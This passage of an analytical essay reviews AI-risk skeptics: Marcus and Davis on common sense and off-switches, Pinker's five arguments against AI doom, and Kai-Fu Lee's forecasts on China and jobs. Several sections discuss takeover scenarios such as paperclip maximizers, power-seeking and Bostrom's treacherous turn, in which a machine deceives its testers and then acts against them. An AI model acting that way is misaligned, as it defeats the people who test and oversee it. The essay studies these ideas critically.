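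5. To answer a "what if" question, it changes a record and reasons forward again. If Thompson had felt a bulge where he keeps his wallet, he would have concluded that the boy had found someone else's.

Nobody had built a program that could do this reliably for ordinary stories, and Marcus and Davis admitted that supplying the knowledge would be hard. Many researchers doubted it was worth trying. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had argued in a widely read essay that over seventy years of research, general methods with more computing power had done better than methods that relied on human knowledge. Marcus replied that the successes Sutton cited came from closed problems such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. He pointed to GPT-2, which had plenty of data. Given a story in which two of six frogs leave a log and three more join,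 it put the number of frogs at seventeen.

Marcus concluded that unless AI systems reason with detailed internal models of the world, "they will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right without understanding what is going on. Later systems can test that prediction, but its wording leaves room for argument because he also allowed for "something analogous" to such models and reasoning. If a network trained on enough text developed such models by itself, that would refute his view that engineers have to design them in, but support his view that understanding requires them.

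### The habits of other engineers

In "Trust", the book's last full chapter, Marcus and Davis argue that besides giving AI common sense, developers should work more like the people who build elevators and aircraft. An extract from the chapter, published in The Economist as *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, lists several of the habits developers should adopt.

Engineers who expect an elevator to carry half a ton make sure it can carry five tons. They also add backups. The space shuttle, for example, had five identical computers and could fly as long as one worked. They include fail-safes to prevent complete disaster if everything else goes wrong, and they rely on well-tested methods where lives are at stake. Marcus and Davis did not want a graduate student testing a new algorithm on the power grid. They thought laws and industry standards should require these engineering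 practices, which they said were largely absent from AI.

Machine learning made these habits hard to adopt. A manufacturer of airplane parts can state the limits within which a part will work, but AI developers had no procedure for guaranteeing the same about a trained network. They tested the network in many situations and hoped it would work in others. A safety margin means little if nobody knows the limit, so this part of the plan depended on better testing methods as well as more careful engineers.

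Marcus and Davis also say in the chapter that some machines are better left unbuilt, or at least that researchers should approach them with extreme care. Robots that can design and build other robots might multiply like an invasive species. Elsewhere, Davis compared them to the rabbits in Australia and noted that a machine could cause this kind of trouble without being superintelligent.

### Why a machine with common sense would not make the world into paperclips

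Marcus and Davis thought the paperclip story came from imagining the mindless systems of their day with far more power. A program that calculates only statistical correlations has no concept of harm, so it cannot avoid causing it. But any AI comparable to a human would need common sense to cope with the ordinary world. So a machine capable enough to be a threat would also be able to understand why nobody wants a world made of paperclips.

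Marcus and Davis put the last step of their argument in two ways, and one is much easier to defend. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an August 2019 interview, Davis said that an AI with common sense "will realize that there's no point" in turning the world into paperclips. But whether something has a point depends on what you are trying to achieve. The orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that knows people have no use for so many paperclips and makes them anyway, and common sense alone does not rule out such a machine.

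The *New York Times* essay makes the more cautious claim that if a machine understands time, space and causality, people can program it to follow a general instruction, such as Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. On this view, common sense makes the instruction usable, but engineers still have to give it. Marcus told *The Economist* that society would eventually have to mandate some built-in values, and that a household robot should recognize the value of human life "before it leaves the factory". This suggests that he did not expect values to come automatically with understanding.

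The cautious claim fits a hybrid model better than a network trained entirely on data. Engineers could write the rule against injuring people into a hybrid model in the same terms that the system uses to reason about people and injuries, whereas a trained network has no obvious place for it. In their essay, Marcus and Davis offer a choice between keeping deep learning but greatly restricting what the machines may do, and changing the approach; "anything else would be too risky", they write. They did not claim that deep learning would become safe as it became more powerful.

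### Ethics as an easy problem

Davis had already argued in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that ethical behavior is not especially hard to build in. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be very good at manipulating people. Davis answered that a good manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, because someone who seems completely amoral will put them off. So Bostrom could not assume that a machine would master the rest of human thought without understanding ethics. Davis thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI".

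Davis suggested a minimum standard for a machine's behavior. Its designers would pick a group of admirable people who are now dead and tell the machine not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine could learn about these people from their biographies. They have to be dead because the machine might otherwise manipulate their opinions. Davis thought the standard would be enough to stop a machine from enslaving or exterminating people, but he did not mean it as a contribution to moral philosophy or a guide to everyday decisions. He admitted that it would be useless until machines understood a great deal more.

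Bostrom also wanted a superintelligence to look for a better morality than the one people have now. Davis thought this was dangerous because the machine might conclude that it should replace humanity with a worthier species. He said he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considered the question for itself.

Davis is convincing about what a machine would understand. He says little about what it would do, only that if an AI can understand human morality, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. This doesn't answer Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the machine understands its makers very well. To answer it, Davis would have needed both a standard simple enough to state and a method for making a machine obey it.

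### Off switches and Neolithic villagers

Davis's second line of defense was to turn the machine off. His review proposes a device deep inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. Since people build the robot, they can make sure that it cannot block the device. In the interview he acknowledged that turning a machine off may do great damage if, for example, it runs the power grid, and that malicious people may deliberately build machines that can't be turned off. The first problem could become serious without any malice, because people come to depend on useful machines. Davis's review had recommended conventional, well-understood programs for the grid and for nuclear weapons.

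He also denied that great intelligence brings great power. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky believed that "if you're smart enough you get to be God", and that Russell believed it to some extent. Davis imagined sending a genius from 2019 to a Neolithic village, where the villagers could kill the visitor no matter how much he knew. Bostrom had noted that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis answered in his review that the much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and that an elephant's brain does not give it dominion over mice.

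The village example shows that intelligence is not enough to gain power, at least for someone who arrives alone and without tools. It is less useful for judging a machine that people have already connected to their computers and factories. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that Bostrom never claimed intelligence could produce omnipotence.

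### Davis's odds, and what would change them

Long (2019), who conducted the interview, was collecting arguments from people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Davis told him there was less than a one in a hundred chance that autonomous AI would be "one of our major problems" within the next two hundred years. He considered the chance that people would use AI to cause serious harm "fairly large". He thought cybercrime, fake news and autonomous weapons were far more urgent than the work of AI safety researchers, although he said he hadn't followed that work closely.

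Davis also said he would be surprised if AI reached human level in every area within fifty years. Computers lacked common sense, researchers did not know how to represent the meaning of language or of what a camera sees, and there was no good theory of learning. He expected these problems to take decades to solve even after the field began to focus on them. But he did not say that human-level AI would take more than two hundred years, so his figure of less than one in a hundred depends heavily on his confidence that people could control such a machine, as well as on his doubts about when they would build it.

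Asked what evidence would change his views, he gave three answers:

- Startling progress toward broad understanding would shorten his timeline and, he said, make the safety problem harder.
- He would also reconsider if some types of AI system turned out to have an inherent tendency toward malevolence or the single-minded pursuit of their own purposes. He called this "wildly unlikely" but "not unimaginable", and said that it was an empirical question.
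- The third was social. People might start developing dangerous systems uncontrollably, and the number of hackers who do damage just for the challenge had already surprised him.

Long asked what progress toward understanding would look like in practice. Davis mentioned his paper on how to devise science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers. He said he would be impressed by a program that could answer all the questions in such a collection, or by one that could read a basic story or watch a film and answer questions about it. He did not say how many questions about the story or film the program would have to get right, or how much he would change his estimates if it did.

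## Steven Pinker: the fear of AI contradicts itself

Steven Pinker's best-known objection to fears of dangerous AI depends much less on evidence than Davis's does. Davis could name evidence that would change his mind, whereas Pinker thinks anyone who considers what intelligence is will see that the frightening stories contradict themselves. Pinker makes his case in a few pages of *Enlightenment Now*, in "Existential Threats", a chapter about how to judge predictions of catastrophe. In an adaptation for the *Globe and Mail*, he wrote that humanity has a finite budget of "resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that exotic dangers distract people from climate change and nuclear war.

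Pinker put AI among the exotic dangers and compared it to the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and in the 1990s experts warned that computers would fail worldwide when 1999 became 2000. Pinker says that very little went wrong, even in countries that had not prepared. Torres, a writer on existential risk, objected in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* that Pinker's own source, a *New York Times* article with a video, described some of the concerns as legitimate. The video also cited a Senate report which said that government and industry had averted a crisis. If repairs prevented the failures, the small number of failures does not show that the warning was wrong.

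Pinker's pages on AI contain five separate arguments, and some are much stronger than others.

### Being smart is not wanting power

Pinker begins with the *Terminator* story, in which intelligent machines decide to rule. His reply, as it appears in Popular Science, runs:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. People combine intelligence with a desire to dominate rivals and gather resources because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive.
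3. An AI would be a product of design, so its makers need not give it those desires.
4. So a superintelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone.

Pinker's example is the shmoo, a creature from the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. He argues that a designed mind, however intelligent, could likewise put serving people ahead of its own survival.

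Bostrom would accept all of this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his remark that a member of a social species might care about rivals and reputation, but an artificial mind need not. Bostrom worried that power is useful even to a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Pinker shows that a machine need not seek power for its own sake, but he does not discuss power as a means to other goals.

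### A contraption of gadgets

Pinker also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have without limit. He calls it a "contraption of gadgets", each holding the knowledge needed for some kind of problem. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. Computers may share some human abilities, such as recognizing faces, and have others that people lack, such as simulating the climate. Pinker concludes that it makes no sense to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", and that the concept of AGI is "barely coherent". Kevin Kelly similarly objected on his website, The Technium, that Bostrom had graphed intelligence along a single line, as if it were loudness in decibels.

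Pinker also thinks people who fear a sudden takeover are picturing Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe and can calculate everything that will ever happen. A real thinker has to propose explanations and test them against the world, one subject at a time. A faster computer can't make a crop ripen or a drug trial finish sooner. Even a machine that had read the whole internet would have only a finite amount of data.

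In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired most of the book but not these pages. He argued that general problem-solving ability clearly exists, whether it takes one number or several to measure it. Isaac Newton had more of it than most people, who have more of it than a chicken. Newton's brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food available to his ancestors, so it was probably nowhere near the limits physics allows.

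Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require a single scale either. A machine that outperformed people in practically every field would meet it, even if it used a separate gadget for each. Pinker's point about knowledge is a better objection, though mainly to a fast takeoff. It is strongest for subjects such as medicine, where experiments take time, and weaker for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check much of its work without waiting for outside results. Programming is also the skill a machine would need to improve its own software.

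### A brain in a vat

Pinker says that even a machine that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He borrows an example from Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction novelist, who asks the reader to imagine being a superintelligent AI that has just designed a faster microprocessor to run on. Designing the chip took an instant, but someone has to make it. A chip factory uses enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, and sealed rooms with airlocks and filters. People have to build the factory and its power supply, ship in the equipment and test everything before the AI can think faster and design the next chip, which needs more construction work.

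Naam's example shows that improving hardware takes time, but it doesn't apply to a machine that finds a better program for the chips it already has. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) quotes Naam as saying only that there are good reasons to think the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, is "not on the immediate horizon".

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker wrote that a machine could not build its own processors, infrastructure and robot limbs unless its human victims worked to give it control of much of the engineered world. He advised against building a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer".

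However, people might cooperate without thinking of themselves as victims. They already build chip factories and connect computers to power grids because it is profitable. Aaronson imagined a mammoth judging the first humans to be clever but small and weak. The mammoth would have been right for a long time, because humans needed time to turn their cleverness into spears. Aaronson estimated that humans took between ten thousand and a million years to become a catastrophe for other animals. Physical obstacles slowed humans down but didn't save the mammoths. He answered the advice not to build the machine by noting that people did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that computer code is much easier to copy.

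### Brilliant and stupid at once

Pinker's sharpest argument is about the machine that means no harm but takes its instructions literally. Besides the paperclip scenario, he lists an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Another, told to make people happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip or, if it learned about happiness from photographs of smiling faces, fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

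Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because each depends on two premises that he finds absurd:

- The designers are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.
- The machine is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet too stupid to understand a simple request.

Pinker supports his objection to the second premise with a claim about what intelligence is. He says an engineer cannot forget to install the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because that ability "*is* intelligence". He says the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means. In his view, a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head only in a television comedy such as *Get Smart*.

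"Self-refuting" is too strong a word for the premise about designers. It may be unlikely that people clever enough to build such a machine would be careless, but it isn't a contradiction. Not every version of the danger requires carelessness, either. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the designers test the machine at length, and it passes because it understands them.

### Food processors and bridges

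Pinker's remaining argument is that AI is like any other technology. Engineers develop it step by step, design it to satisfy several conditions, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it, so they will find its faults early and correct them. He supports this with a remark by Russell about bridges, but critics disputed his use of Russell.

Pinker defended the argument in an email to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted it on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He complained that people who spread fear of AI imagine an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. Nobody builds complex technology to do one thing regardless of the consequences, he wrote ("Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard"), so nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips.

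Food processors have guards because somebody worried that people would cut their fingers. The comparison gives us reason to expect that worrying about a machine can make it safer, but it doesn't show that the worry is a delusion.

The 2019 essay offers better evidence. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. According to Pinker, governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and changing rules and designs in response. The record is impressive, but the method depends on people studying accidents after they happen. It should work for AI if the first failures are small and people notice them, but a first serious failure of the kind Bostrom described might leave no survivors to study it.

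### Can Pinker have it both ways?

Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis almost as Bostrom stated it when he argues about motives. Goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", so a brilliant machine could want anything, even to be eaten. But when he argues about misstated goals, he suggests that a machine that wanted only paperclips would not be intelligent at all. In the email to Coyne he wrote that such an AI is "certainly A, but it is not in the least bit I". If intelligence does not fix a machine's goals, it is unclear why it should rule out that one.

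Aaronson pointed out within weeks of the book's publication that the argument about paperclips was "in fundamental tension" with what Pinker had said about gadgets and motives. If intelligence is a set of tools that can serve any motive, it can serve a motive that looks insane. People have often used great intelligence to pursue aims that others find base or bizarre.

Pinker's account of intelligence names two abilities, interpreting what people mean and balancing conflicting goals. A machine could have both whatever its goals were, so part of the conflict disappears. A con artist, for example, is very good at working out what people mean but uses that skill to cheat them. A machine can likewise balance only the goals it has, and if the town's safety isn't one of them, balancing them well won't protect the town from flooding.

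If Pinker means only that an intelligent machine would understand what people want, his claim is consistent with what he said about motives, but it doesn't show that the machine would be safe. If he means that the machine would also do what people want, then it would be safe, but its goals would no longer be extraneous to its intelligence.

On the most charitable reading of Pinker, the designers supply the machine's goals. They might build a machine that aims to do what its users mean, within limits the designers set. Intelligence did not produce that aim, so Pinker's point about motives stands. But greater intelligence makes the machine better at achieving it. Flooding the town would defeat the aim, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to do it. Pinker could then accept the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds are possible and still deny that anyone is likely to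 build the dangerous ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* defends a similar distinction and argues that moving from possibility to likelihood exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

This reading makes Pinker consistent, but it also means that the scenarios do not refute themselves. The danger then depends on whether engineers can give a machine the aim of doing what people mean, rather than some other aim that produces the same behavior in tests. Defining intelligence can't settle that question, though Pinker seemed to try in *Enlightenment Wars*, a year after the book came out. He wrote that unless an AI's workings are transparent enough for engineers to make it respect human goals and stay within limits, "it won't be truly intelligent". Even if we use the word that way, a machine that isn't truly intelligent could still flood a town.

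In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that risk proponents also use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a machine could escape human control requires general intelligence, while the claim that it could have any goal requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might be able to question its goals. This could help Pinker explain why a superintelligence would not keep making paperclips, but only if he gave up the idea that goals are extraneous to intelligence. Even then, the machine might question its goal and decide to keep it.

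### How the case changed between 2015 and 2019

Pinker had made an earlier and more consistent version of the case when the website Edge asked its contributors about machines that think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) said that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that robot-makers would build in safeguards, using the common sense that goes into table saws and space heaters. He accused the prophets of AI doom of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and noted that they never imagined an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

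He also considered a machine so good at pursuing one goal, such as obtaining energy, that it would override others, such as human safety. He answered that AI was progressing so slowly that engineers would have plenty of time to design precautions, not that an intelligent machine could never behave this way. That answer is compatible with all his claims about motives. The conflict Aaronson noticed arose in the 2018 book, where Pinker added that intelligence consists of balancing goals and understanding intentions.

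His view of general intelligence changed too. In 2015 he wrote that a machine could in principle duplicate and exceed the powers of the human mind, but that this probably wouldn't happen because nobody would have a lasting economic reason to build one. He compared this to the car, which was invented without anyone having to duplicate the horse. By 2018 he thought the idea of AGI was barely coherent.

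The 2019 essay appeared in *Possible Minds*, a collection of responses to Norbert Wiener's book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Pinker repeated most of the 2018 text but put more weight on society, arguing that people who predict technological disaster overlook the laws, habits and institutions that keep technology under control. One of his examples was government surveillance. He wrote that rich democracies have long been able to put a camera in every bar and bedroom, but have not done so because their citizens would not accept it. This is evidence that institutions can restrain the people who use a technology, but weaker evidence that they can restrain a technology that might act against its users' wishes.

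### Claims that events can test

Although Pinker's main argument is about concepts, he made several factual claims along the way:

- As far as he knew, there were "no projects to build an AGI". This was wrong when he wrote it, since DeepMind and OpenAI had both made general intelligence their stated aim. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* later described an industry consensus that AGI would arrive by 2030 or sooner.
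- There were "no signs of foom". A sign would be AI systems doing a growing share of the work of improving AI, with the improvements coming faster as a result.
- No program had "made a move toward taking over the lab".
- Automation would not eliminate jobs very quickly. Pinker quoted a NASA report from 1965 that called man the cheapest all-purpose computer that unskilled labor could mass-produce.
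- Engineers would find it easier to automate driving than everyday chores such as emptying a dishwasher or changing a diaper, and even self-driving cars were not yet ready for city streets.
- In the 2019 essay, he said that AI worked only on problems that needed no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". In *Enlightenment Wars*, he reported that many experts thought deep learning had "hit a wall", and said that a translation network could not paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it.

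Pinker also claimed that most AI experts were not losing sleep over superintelligence. This is harder to check than it looks, because an expert who thinks superintelligence is far away may still worry about it. In a survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, 67.5% of respondents said it was more than 25 years away. Russell wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had given this answer.

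## Kai-Fu Lee: jobs and US–China rivalry are the real stakes

Kai-Fu Lee thought that AI could bring American unemployment close to the level of the Great Depression, whereas Steven Pinker did not expect automation to eliminate jobs very quickly and Melanie Mitchell guessed that AI would not cause massive unemployment. Lee also thought that China was about to catch up with the United States in AI. These two forecasts take up most of *AI Superpowers*. Lee gave dates for both, so they are easier to check than most of what the other skeptics wrote.

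Lee was born in Taiwan, earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon and worked for Apple and Microsoft before running Google's business in China. In 2009 he founded the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. In a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations lecture, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said that the firm invested almost entirely in China and that AI was its biggest area. He therefore knew Chinese AI companies firsthand, but he also stood to profit if other people believed in them.

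### One breakthrough in sixty years

Lee was not worried about superintelligence, partly because he thought AI had seen only one true breakthrough in sixty years, deep learning. In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) wrote that nearly everything in the news since then, from Go programs to cancer diagnosis, was the same method applied to a new problem. He compared it to electricity, which people went on to use for cooking, lighting and trains without another discovery on the same scale. He argued that AI had likewise moved from an era of discovery to an "era of implementation".

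Lee thought this also explained the public's fear. In his view, engineers were using one algorithm in more and more places, and people who read about another breakthrough in the newspaper every day might conclude that machines were quickly approaching human intelligence.

Deep learning, as he described it, works in a single subject, needs a huge amount of data about that subject, and needs a goal that a computer can measure, such as fewer unpaid loans. AGI would have to overcome these limits. In a 2020 interview, Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, Lee listed the abilities that it would need:

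- learning in several domains
- learning that does not depend on any particular domain
- understanding natural language
- commonsense reasoning
- planning
- learning from a small number of examples

He said getting there would take a string of advances, each at least as important as deep learning. In 2018 he had put the number at "dozens". An emotionally intelligent robot might also need self-awareness, humor, love, empathy and an appreciation of beauty.

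Lee was less careful about dates than about abilities. In the 2018 essay he wrote that we don't "even know enough to estimate" how far away general AI is. But in a lecture the same year he was "pretty confident" that it would not arrive within twenty years, and in 2020 he called it "many decades away". A single breakthrough in sixty years is also a poor basis for predicting when the next will come, because it is hard to estimate a rate from one event.

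A different weakness of the list is that Lee assumes each ability on it will need its own discovery, though one advance might supply several. Large language models, which are deep learning networks trained to predict text, can discuss many subjects and pick up a new task from a few examples. This one approach has brought progress on at least three items on Lee's list. That doesn't show that the rest will follow, but it makes the number of missing breakthroughs a weak guide to how far AI still has to go.

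Lee did not rule out superintelligence. He told his audience that a responsible scientist a thousand years ago would have seen no way for people to fly. But he thought people could do plenty of damage with the AI they already had. *Plus* magazine's review of *AI Superpowers* quotes his remark that present AI can't create a superintelligence that destroys civilization, but that "we humans may prove more than up to that task ourselves".

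Lee worried most about job losses, then about security. A virus on an ordinary computer is foreign code that someone can find, but a trained network is a giant array of numbers that its owners keep adjusting as new data comes in. Lee did not know how anyone would notice if a hacker changed a few of those numbers so that a security camera no longer recognized a terrorist's face. Hackers could also take over self-driving cars and use them as weapons.

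### Why implementation would favor China

Lee argued that in an era of discovery, the country with the most brilliant researchers wins, and that was plainly the United States. But in an era of implementation, he thought, a country can do very well with competent engineers who apply known methods. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *AI Superpowers*, Lee said an AI superpower needs four things: abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive government.

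Lee thought data mattered most. One of the companies he had funded made an app that decides in about two seconds whether to lend someone money. Its network uses all the data it can get from the phone to keep the share of unpaid loans low. It finds whatever predicts repayment, including things no bank would consider. For example, the charge left in an applicant's battery is slightly correlated with repayment. Each new loan adds an example, and the network makes fewer mistakes as examples accumulate.

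Lee estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as an American equivalent and learned three to four times as much about each, giving it roughly ten times the data. Chinese people used their phones to pay taxes and to pay for taxis, meals and bicycles, and he said that even beggars held up codes for passers-by to scan. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, the interviewer asked whether Tencent, which owns WeChat, had more data than Google. Lee conceded that Google probably had more users because it operates worldwide. But he doubted that data from Estonia would help Google in India, and he said the average Chinese internet user spent half their time online in WeChat.

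Lee's argument about engineers also relied on numbers. By his count, Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among the world's top thousand or so AI experts, but China had more of the next hundred thousand and many more of the next million. Lee thought this left China "fully equipped" to build AI products, though not to overturn the field with a new idea.

Lee called Chinese entrepreneurs gladiators. They had come up through a market where competitors copied each other's products, used dirty tricks and worked punishing hours. American companies had usually sent salespeople to run their Chinese offices, and these managers set themselves easy targets and hoped for a promotion back home. Lee admitted that Chinese business practices would look ugly to Silicon Valley, but he thought they produced good products.

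The Chinese government's support for AI mattered more as a signal than as a source of money. In 2017 AlphaGo played a teenage Chinese champion, a match Lee called China's "Sputnik moment", and that July the central government published a national plan for AI. As far as Lee knew, the plan had no central funding attached, but Chinese banks still became more willing to buy AI software after reading it, including from companies he had invested in. Local governments were also building infrastructure for AI. One new city the size of Chicago was to have roads on two levels, with pedestrians and cyclists on the upper one, to make room for self-driving vehicles. In the United States, meanwhile, the truckers' union was asking President Trump to keep driverless trucks off the highways.

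Lee's whole argument depends on the claim that no new breakthrough was coming. He acknowledged this at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he granted that the premise "may very well be wrong" and that if another technology made some kind of learning dramatically better, the United States would probably lead. His calm about superintelligence rested on the same premise, so a breakthrough would weaken both positions.

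### The four waves and their scores

Lee divided AI into four waves, all under way but at different stages, and split a hundred points between the US and China for their strength in each. The table takes these ratings from *The Four Waves Of AI*, a blog post by the investor Michael Brown (2021), and lists China's share first.

| Wave | What it does | Balance in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
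| Internet AI | Learns from clicks and purchases what to show each user | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business AI | Finds patterns in the records of banks, hospitals, insurers and courts | United States far ahead | 30–70 |
| Perception AI | Sees and hears through cameras, microphones and other sensors | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous AI | Moves and handles things, as in self-driving cars and fruit-picking robots | 10–90 | 50–50 |

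A reader's notes on the book, *AI Superpowers Kai Fu Lee*, give its overall forecast for 2023 as 22 to 18 in China's favor, which is the total of the last column if each wave is worth ten points. China's narrow lead depended on perception AI. Without that row, the United States would have been ahead by 16 to 14. The total also treats face recognition and business software as equally important, which Lee had no particular reason to assume.

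The ratings are an experienced investor's judgments, not measurements. Lee was also inconsistent about when China would take the lead. At the time of the book's launch, The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018) reported that he gave China five years, while Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018) took the book to mean within a decade, or by 2028. Xing's *A tale of two tech giants* (2018), in China Daily, reported a talk in Shanghai where Lee said that the United States was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research. He did not think this would help it much, because researchers publish their results openly.

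### Who was ahead five years later

By most measures, China was behind the United States in 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which combines many national indicators into a single score, gave the United States 70 and China 40 for that year. American institutions produced 61 notable machine learning models and Chinese institutions 15. Private investment in AI was $67 billion in the United States and less than $8 billion in China. China led in patents, with nearly three times as many granted. The investment figures leave out Chinese government money, which was a large part of Lee's case, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The Wire China quoted Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, who called the forecast of Chinese leadership "premature" and said that the United States dominated in both influential research and products.

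The most important reason was the one Lee had allowed for. He had said that America would benefit from any technology that made "some kind of learning dramatically better", and the transformer did this for language. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, a year before his book appeared, and the large language models built on it became the center of the industry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lee could reply that a transformer is still deep learning, so the world never left the era of implementation. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (2024), which cites Lee, found that the leading companies in the field were mostly American, with China becoming a formidable competitor.

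Language models also weakened his argument about data. They learn mainly from text, much of which anyone can collect from the public web, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. Lee's tenfold advantage was in the kind of data that internet companies wanted in 2018, such as records of what hundreds of millions of people bought for lunch. Those records help a company recommend restaurants, but they are much less useful for teaching a network to write.

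He also gave too little weight to computing power. He left it out of his four requirements for an AI superpower, though elsewhere in the book he listed it with data and engineers as something AI needs. American companies designed the fastest AI chips, and in October 2022 the United States began restricting their export to China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls hardware the clearest American advantage, but it also describes China as having a growing edge in energy, which data centers use in large amounts.

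Estimates of the gap in computing power conflict. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States in March 2025 and about 15% in China. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese research academy's estimate that China has 39% of "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States has 31%. The two estimates probably cover different sets of machines. Training the most advanced models requires very large clusters of fast chips, so the supercomputer figures are more relevant to the race to build those models. Capacity spread over many smaller sites could still run many everyday applications, which were what Lee had in mind.

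His record is mixed even on everyday applications. He predicted that Chinese companies would be more profitable because they were more willing to adjust their algorithms to make money, but *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* reports that Chinese AI firms still lag in overall profitability. His boldest rating, 80 to 20 in perception AI, is harder to judge. Lee said in 2018 that the world's most valuable companies in speech recognition, face recognition and drones were all Chinese, but national indexes that combine papers, models and investment don't show whether that lead grew.

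Lee was right that the contest would have two main players. A later article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the AI world "bipolar" and counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) scores the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4 on its own index. That is much closer than 70 to 40, but the two indexes measure different things, so comparing them cannot show that China caught up in between. Lee's warning that Chinese technology companies had become serious rivals was sounder than his scores, and it came when many Americans still thought of those companies as copycats.

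### How he arrived at half of all jobs

Lee thought the rivalry mattered less than what AI would do to workers in both countries. Strategic Finance quotes his prediction that within fifteen years AI would "technically be able to replace around 40-50% of jobs" in the United States. He expected this to cause "tremendous social disorder", which he called the real threat from AI.

In another adaptation from the book, *Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, Lee explained where the figure came from. Economists had already published very different estimates. A study from Oxford had found that 47% of American jobs could be automated within a decade or two, and a report for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had put only 9% at high risk. Much of the difference came from method. The Oxford researchers had judged whole occupations, while others broke each occupation into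 tasks and asked how many of them a machine could do. Lee built his own estimate in four steps:

1. He began with 38%, the share of American jobs that the accounting firm PwC, counting tasks, considered at high risk by the early 2030s.
2. He added about 10% for jobs in industries that new companies would rebuild around AI.
3. The total, 48%, became a range of 40% to 50% that machines would be technically capable of doing within ten to twenty years.
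4. He then allowed for regulation, inertia, social friction and newly created jobs. These might cut the actual net unemployment from AI to between 20% and 25%, or even to between 10% and 20%.

The second step is Lee's own. An economist who lists a news editor's tasks will find dozens that a machine cannot do, such as judging whether an article is suitable or talking to reporters, and will conclude that the job is fairly safe. The founders of Toutiao, a Chinese news app, wanted to show people stories they would read, so they had an algorithm choose the stories and hired no editors. They never tried to automate the tasks on the economist's list. No editor at Toutiao lost a job, but if the app takes readers from newspapers, editors elsewhere will lose theirs. Lee was surely right that counting tasks misses this kind of job loss.

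His arithmetic is less convincing. The 10% is an investor's estimate, and he shows no calculation for it. By adding it to PwC's 38%, he assumes that the two groups of jobs do not overlap. Yet he expected the rebuilding to hit fast food and financial services especially hard, and many jobs there are routine enough to be in PwC's figure already. His starting point matters even more. The OECD's researchers had also counted tasks, and starting from their 9% would have given him a total below 20%.

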